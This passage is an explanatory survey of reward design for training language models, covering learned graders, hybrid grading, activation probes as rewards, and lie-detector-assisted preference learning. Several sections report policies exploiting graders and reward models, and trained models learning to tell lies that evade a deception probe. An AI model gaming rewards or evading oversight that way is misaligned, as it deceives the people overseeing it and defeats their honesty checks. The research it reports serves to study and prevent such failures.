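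Experiments with random errors are also a poor guide to how accurate a learned grader must be, because a learned grader's errors are systematic. The Qwen policy still learned when 40% of its rewards were reversed at random, which is equivalent to a grader with 60% accuracy. But Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which training with learned graders made the policy worse when the graders were at most 81% accurate, and improved it when they were at least 92% accurate.

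### Combining rules with learned graders

The usual way to combine rules with a learned grader is Huang and colleagues' hybrid, in which rules check every answer first and the learned grader rechecks those the rules reject. The hybrid added 25.7% to their training time. TinyV, a similar system that Gupta and Joshi describe, has a 1.5-billion-parameter grader that made each training step only 6% longer and raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

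A hybrid grader accepts an answer if either the rules or the learned grader accepts it. It therefore recovers some correct answers that the rules reject, but keeps all of the learned grader's false positives. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, every run in which the policy exploited the grader used a hybrid. They recommend using rules alone when the rules accept nearly all correct answers, and otherwise a hybrid, preferably with a learned grader that gives its verdict directly.

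Another method uses the learned grader only to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers. It sends about 10% of the rejected answers to the grader, a small model, and adjusts the training updates for the estimated false negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, with real graders this raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over using rules alone, but it failed when the reference answers were the model's own mistakes.

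Learned graders can also check the reasoning in a solution, which rule-based answer checkers do not. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model judges the policy's solutions during training. Its verdicts matched the automatic answer checker's 85% to 90% of the time, and in some of the disagreements the checker had accepted the answer but the reasoning was faulty. Using a learned grader as the only reward is risky. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy whose accuracy fell from 71% to 31% as it exploited a reward model that scores reasoning steps. Consulting that model only when every attempt at a problem had failed the answer check avoided the exploitation.

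If a fully reliable check exists but takes too many resources to run at every step, training can use it at some steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed grader with an error-free one. With the error-free grader on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing whatever the flawed grader rewarded, alongside correct arithmetic.

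## Probes inside language models as rewards

A grader can compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer, but a long biography has no reference answer. A stronger model can check each claim in the biography by searching the web, but this costs too much when training produces millions of texts. A language model's internal state often contains information about whether a claim is true, and using that information as the reward costs less.

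### What a probe reads

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations *z* by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and converts the result to a probability:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · z + b))).

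Training the probe changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model, so a few labels can be enough. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward probe whose 3,766 labels cost about $2.43.

A probe can also be more accurate than the model's own stated judgment. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Google's language model Gemma-3-12B write 256 possible responses to each of its doubtful claims. The responses chosen by probes dealt properly with false claims 34% of the time, compared with 22% for those chosen using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10.

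### Rewarding retractions and corrections

The team wanted to reduce *hallucinations*, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They gave Gemma about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and the lives of particular people. Its answers contained about 65 checkable claims each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked about five million of these claims and found no support for 23% of them. Gemma then tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the results. Gemma's corrections fixed the error 14.7% of the time, and its retractions withdrew the right claim 69.4% of the time.

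The team used Gemini's labels to train four probes, somewhat larger than the linear kind:

- One finds the claims in a text.
- One estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- One estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error.
- One estimates the probability that a retraction withdrew the right claim.

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer and the first two probes flag its doubtful claims. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 responses, each of which may keep, retract or correct the claim. An unreadable response earns −0.2, and a response that is vague or keeps the claim earns 0. Otherwise the reward is the relevant probe's probability, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. The program multiplies the reward for retractions by 0.65, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it.

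This multiplier encourages the policy to correct a claim when the correction is likely to succeed, and to retract the claim otherwise. A retraction with a 90% chance of success earns about 0.59. A correction with an 80% chance earns 0.80, but one with a 50% chance earns less than the retraction.

The multiplier alone didn't prevent the policy from favoring retractions. After 60 training steps, the policy properly retracted 50% of the false claims that the probes caught, up from 13%, but fixed less than 3%, down from 4%. The program also lowers the reward for retractions whenever they exceed 40% of the total. By step 360, the policy fixed 17% of the false claims and retracted 36%.

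### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

When a probe *g* reads the activations of the policy it is used to train, its score for a text *x* is g(z(x; θ)), where z(x; θ) denotes the activations and θ the policy's parameters. Training can raise this score by changing the text or by changing how the network represents the same text. The second change would raise the reward without making the text's claims more accurate.

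Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, with parameters θ₀, so the score g(z(x; θ₀)) depends only on the text. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that it isn't enough to stop the training algorithm from adjusting the policy's activations directly through the probe, because every update still changes the policy's parameters, which can change its activations for the same text.

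A frozen copy protects only the activations. The probe is still a frozen classifier of texts, so the policy can still learn to produce texts that the probe misclassifies. The readability check and the cap at 0.95 give some protection against this.

After training, the reward probes selected equally good responses whether they read activations from the frozen copy or the trained policy. *Features as Rewards*, a summary by Goodfire, where the team works, takes this as evidence that changing behavior was easier than changing the activations. But training didn't reward the policy for changing its activations, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if the reward had depended on them.

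Fel and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using rewards based on activations to reduce harmful answers. A fixed measurement on a frozen copy of the model produced policies that were less harmful and easier to monitor than those trained with the continuously updated probes they tested, and equally useful. Retraining protected GAIL's discriminator from exploitation, but evidently it isn't always safer for a probe.

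In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programming exercises of suitable difficulty, meaning that another model solved them in one to three of eight attempts. They used a probe on a frozen copy to predict suitability and rewarded the model accordingly. The share of suitable exercises rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. The team measured this by having the other model attempt the exercises, so the gain doesn't depend on the probe's predictions. But even with the copy frozen, training against a single probe made the exercises converge on one topic. Using the lowest score from several probes reduced this convergence and kept most of the gain.

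The same team found that held-out accuracy was not enough for choosing a probe. A probe can classify held-out examples well and still give almost the same score to everything the current policy writes, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but adding it to the reward made performance collapse. In robotics, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that selecting actions for higher scores on a policy's internal features didn't improve task success.

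### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The main result in Prasad and colleagues' paper is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test questions. This figure measures the trained model combined with a correction process that runs as it writes. Probes flag doubtful claims, the model writes 32 responses to each one, and a program inserts the best response into the text. The model then continues writing with the retraction or correction in its context.

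The published counts, averaged over three training runs, show how much each part contributes.

| | False claims per text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 |
| Trained model, with responses inserted | 9.6 |
| After allowing for the claims that the responses resolve | 7.4 |

The first step removes 10% of the original false claims, and it is the only part of the reduction that comes from the trained model writing more accurately by itself. This improvement is a little surprising, since the reward was for handling flagged claims and not for making fewer false ones.

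The second step contributes 35 percentage points. Once the text contains a retraction or correction, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. Goodfire reports a 24.9% reduction when the original model's own responses are inserted, so much of this effect doesn't require training.

The last 13 points are the net effect of the responses on the claims they address. The responses resolve about 3.1 false claims per text but wrongly retract or "correct" about 0.9 true ones. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by it more than a third of the time, while the trained model almost never did. This follows from the reward formula, which gives 0 for keeping a claim, even a true one, so a perfect probe for judging corrections wouldn't have prevented it.

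Training still made a large difference to the whole system. With the same detection probes and inserted responses, the original model had a reduction of about 31%. A model trained to imitate the graded examples reached 39.4% in a single run. The model trained by reinforcement learning reached about 57% with one response per claim, and choosing the best of 32 added very little.

### Costs and side effects

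Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818. The team estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much:

32,768 responses × 300 steps × $0.035 per search = $344,064.

The estimate leaves out Gemini's other charges, but it also leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data. Gemini checked about five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses, which would cost roughly $58,000 at the same fee per request. Including this cost brings the saving on a first training run closer to sixfold, though later runs can reuse the probes.

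The trained model made 63.4 claims per text and the original made 63.6, so the drop in false claims didn't come from making fewer claims. With responses inserted, the number fell to 59.1, which is still far too small a change to explain the drop. The trained model's scores on ten standard benchmarks were mostly within a point of the original's, though it lost two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a blind comparison, Gemini rated the trained model's text better 50.9% of the time.

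The inserted responses caused one visible problem. About 3% of texts went off course, usually after the model had wrongly challenged the question's premise. In one answer about a real court case, the model retracted its claim to know the case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

The biggest weakness is that Gemini both labeled the training data and judged the results. Any false corrections that Gemini tends to accept would earn reward in training and count as successes in the evaluation. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand, which should have revealed frequent errors. But the 58% is a reduction in claims that Gemini labeled false, and an independent fact-check could give a different figure.

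### A lie detector that helps label preferences

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe where the reward partly favored deception. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer says that nothing has. An answer counts as deceptive only if the conversation directly contradicts it.

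The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth, while expensive ones recognize lies and reject them. A linear probe, trained on 5% of the data, serves as a lie detector and sends suspicious answers to the expensive reviewers. A simple rule stands in for both kinds of reviewer and assigns these rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
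|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these rewards into preferences between the two answers. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that a lie the detector misses is preferred to the truthful answer about 73% of the time, and a lie it catches about 12% of the time. The policy then learns from these preferences, and the detector is not used again after labeling.

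The best possible policy under these rewards still lies, provided that the detector misses its lies. How much lying pays depends on the detector's *true positive rate* *t*, which here means the share of lies it catches. If the policy can't influence which lies the detector catches, a lie earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so honesty has the higher expected reward whenever *t* is above one third. A detector just above that threshold would be enough if its errors were random, but it was not nearly enough in the experiments.

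### When training produced honest policies

Cundy and Gleave trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, with two algorithms. GRPO scores the policy's own answers with a reward model trained on the preferences. DPO trains the policy directly on the existing pairs of answers, so the policy generates no answers during training. The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 questions.

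| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change from honesty to deception was abrupt. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, over 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive, and the detector used in labeling missed nearly all of them. At *t* = 0.7, ordinary lies from the dataset would receive an average reward of −0.1, so the policies could not have gained by lying at random. They had evidently exploited the detector's errors by learning to produce lies that it missed.

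With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got weaker but stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO scores several answers to the same question and reinforces the ones that do best, whereas DPO trains on only one fixed pair. The original Llama model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, so DPO is better described as adding little deception than as making the model honest.

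The KL penalty mattered most with weaker detectors. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, roughly 90% of answers were deceptive and undetected under a weak penalty, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The penalty can only preserve honesty that the starting policy already has, and in these experiments that policy was mostly honest.

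A strong detector also helps indirectly. It leaves few missed lies in the preference data, so the reward model trains on few examples in which a lie earns more than the truth. When Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on exact rewards instead of noisy preferences, the detector had to catch roughly 15 percentage points more lies before the policies became honest. The more accurate reward model made deception more likely because the exact rewards favored undetected lies.

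The detector may not be the best use of expensive reviewers when lies are common. Half the answers in this dataset are lies, and with a detector that catches 80% of them, reviewers see about 45% of all answers, counting the examples used to train the detector. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, the average reward for a lie is then −0.4. If the same number of answers were chosen for review at random, the average would be about 0.6, which is still less than the reward for the truth, and a policy can't learn to avoid random checks. The detector has a clearer advantage when lies are rare.

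### Larger models and unfamiliar text

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters, keeping the KL divergence from the starting policy near 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for the largest, which is still high for such a sensitive detector. The larger reward models didn't cause more deception, partly because the larger starting policies were more honest. But the team trained only one 405-billion-parameter policy at most settings.

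The detector also needs training data similar to the text it will judge. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same dataset it was tested on wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers for Llama. Detectors trained on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen models, the false alarm rate rose from 1.9% to at least 43%. Undetected deception hardly changed, but Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that so many false alarms can make the expensive reviews impractical.

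These studies use conversations in which the evidence of a lie is visible in the text, so another model could detect the lie by reading the conversation, without a probe. Lies about something only the lying model knows are harder to detect. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that, in a more realistic programming task, combining a strong enough KL penalty with a strong enough penalty from a deception probe reliably produced honest policies.

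### Why the two approaches had different results

Prasad and colleagues saw no obvious exploitation, while Cundy and Gleave saw a great deal. Reading the original model's activations can't explain the difference, because both groups did so. Prasad and colleagues ran their probes on a frozen copy throughout training, and Cundy and Gleave ran theirs on the dataset before training the policy. Cundy and Gleave's deceptive GRPO policies therefore exploited the detector without being able to change the activations it had read.

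The KL penalty doesn't seem to explain it either. Cundy and Gleave normally used a coefficient of 0.1 and measured divergence from a fixed starting policy. Prasad and colleagues used 0.02 and, after 192 of the 360 steps, replaced the reference policy with the current one. The coefficients aren't directly comparable because the rewards have different scales, but the penalty doesn't appear to have restrained the policy more tightly in the hallucination experiment.

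A more likely explanation is which responses each experiment rewards most. In the hallucination experiment, a successful correction gets the highest reward, so if the probes are accurate, the highest-reward response is also the one the designers want. In the lie-detector experiment, a lie that the detector misses gets the highest reward by design. Training that finds the detector's errors therefore maximizes the reward as specified, and the policy becomes less honest as it gets better at earning reward.

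The two experiments also differ in how well they could detect exploitation. Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o to identify deceptive answers independently of the detector, and its judgments agreed with people's 91% of the time. Prasad and colleagues could detect a policy that exploited differences between the probes and Gemini, but not one that exploited errors the probes had learned from Gemini.
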